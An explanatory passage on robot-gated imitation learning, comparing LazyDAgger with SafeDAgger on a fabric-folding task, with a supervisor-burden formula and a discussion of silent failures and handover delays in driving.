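In robot-gated learning, the robot decides when to ask a person to take over, so the person no longer has to watch all the time, and the start of each takeover is recorded. In *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot predicts how far its next action would be from the one a person would choose, and asks for help if the gap is too large. It takes control back only when the gap is much smaller, which stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

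They measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = L × C + D

The total time is CL + D, where C is the number of times control changes hands in either direction, L is the time each change takes, and D is the time the person spends acting. Measuring time in actions, ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 changes and take 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each provide the same amount of help in 4L + 20. If a change takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

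Hoque and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to smooth, align and fold fabric while a person helped through a point-and-click screen. They compared it with SafeDAgger, an earlier method that hands control back as soon as the robot predicts it can continue without help.

| Over 10 attempts | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Changes of control | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the person | 34 | 43 |

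Longer takeovers required a little more work from the person but far fewer interruptions. They may also produce better corrections, because a person who keeps control for longer has time to settle. Hoque and colleagues did not measure this effect, and the expectation is based on drivers.

If people attend to the robot only when it asks for help, the absence of a takeover shows that the robot didn't ask, and the learner can't count it as approval. In the Bayes example, the hit rate for errors that the robot doesn't recognise would be close to zero. Both of LazyDAgger's failures, and three of SafeDAgger's, came when the robot's next action was far from the person's and it didn't ask for help. These are silent failures too, and the supervisor has even less reason to be watching.

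The method also assumes that the task can pause during the handover. A robot arm can hold a piece of fabric still until somebody arrives, but a car at 30 m/s covers about 80 m in an average takeover time, and the person who takes control may not yet know what is in the next lane. To give them time to find out, the car has to predict that it will need help and request it early. If it detects its limits only on reaching them, the correction will be late and hurried, however clear the request.
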